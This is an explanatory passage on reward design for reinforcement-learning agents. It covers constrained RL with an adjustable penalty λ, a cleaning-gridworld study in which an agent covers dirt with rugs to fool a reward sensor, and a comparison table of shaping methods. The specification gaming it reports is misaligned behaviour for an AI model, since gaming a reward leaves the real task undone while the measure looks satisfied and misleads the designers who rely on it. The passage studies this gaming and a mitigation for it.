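With a penalty, the agent still gains from the unwanted behavior whenever it earns more than it loses. *Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit instead. The agent maximizes its expected return G while keeping an expected cost C, such as the share of failed episodes, at or below a limit d:

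maximize E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A common way to keep C within a limit is to train the agent on G − λC and adjust λ automatically. The algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is safely below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty.

A limit on the failure rate suits the problem of agents that take risks to save time. Suppose a designer allows 5% of episodes to fail on the version of the invented level with ten risky leaps, each with a 4% chance of death. An otherwise perfect agent can take one leap and finish 96% of the time, but taking two would break the limit because it would finish only 92% of the time. The designer sets the acceptable failure rate directly, and the agent uses whatever its other failures leave of that allowance to save time.

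The limit has to cover every kind of failure. If it covers only deaths, an agent can satisfy it by standing still. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned a policy that meets a limit on all failures, and raising λ gives it no information about how to finish the level. A constraint therefore works better once the agent can complete the level.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a related method in a 5 × 5 room. The agent could pick up four pieces of dirt and take them to a bin, or cover them with rugs. A sensor determined the reward by counting the cells that didn't look dirty. The method subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. These penalties are fixed, though Osei also describes a version with a limit.

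| Result at the end of training | Sensor reward only | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces of dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

The sensor's readings didn't distinguish the two agents, although only one did any cleaning. The improvement isn't due to the penalty alone. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of experience came from demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's cleaning fell back toward the level of the agent without the fix.

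Osei proves that in this room, the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of times the agent cheated by covering or keeping dirt. If a program stopped the agent from cheating more than K times, the dirt delivered would therefore be at most K less than the sensor's gain in every episode, not just on average.

By the same accounting, the second agent still cheated once. It picked up a third piece of dirt and was carrying it when the episode ended. Discounting may explain this. Picking up dirt earns 1, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the last step. With γ = 0.95 and at least 14 steps left, that penalty is worth less than 1, so the agent gains by picking up dirt even if it never delivers it. It also couldn't see how many steps were left. (The totals for the first agent don't agree. A reading of 23 means that three dirty cells no longer looked dirty, but the accounting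 lists only two.)

A real platform game is much harder. Osei trained and tested the agents on one fixed layout, and the penalty covered two ways of cheating that were already known. The proof assumes there are no others, but in a platform game the designer usually learns of a glitch only after an agent has used it.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method needs beyond an ordinary learning algorithm.

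| Method | What people supply | Extra computing | Access to the game | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shaped reward | A few numbers | Almost none | Position, deaths and the flag | Exploits of those numbers |
| Curiosity | No examples or judgements | A prediction network | The screen | Endless novelty, or no reason to keep finishing |
| Rising memory values | A short recording | A very large search | All memory, and the ability to save and restore | Counters that rise while the agent waits |
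| Reward from video | Tens of recordings or more | A video network | The screen | Quiet spots, and places the route visits twice |
| Reward from a judge | Instructions or many human choices | Judging and a reward network | Clips, images or captions | Plays that only look good, and a faulty success test |
| Limit on failures | A limit and a definition of failure | Adjusting λ | A record of each failure | Exploits that the definition misses |

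A simple shaped reward compares well with these alternatives because it needs little computing and no recordings, and the designer can work out most of its failures by hand before training. The designer can also check a reward learned from video or from a judge by using it to score recorded plays, but it is harder to tell why a play scored too high. A curiosity bonus is harder still to check in advance because it changes as the agent learns.

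Even when an agent does poorly, its reward may not need replacing. Reversing the segments of World 1-1 roughly halved the completion rate of one of Ponnock and Ho's agents, so an easier opening may help more than a new reward. Vasan and colleagues' results suggest that even a plain time penalty can work better than a more elaborate guiding reward if the agent often reaches the goal by chance.

The alternatives are most useful when the shaping reward leaves a particular problem unsolved. If the reward ranks plays correctly but the agent never finds the springboard, a small curiosity bonus or some recorded runs could help. Recordings are also useful if the route is too complicated to describe in code. A judge makes sense if the designer cares about something the game doesn't measure, such as style. If the agent can finish but takes too many risks, a limit on failures addresses that directly.
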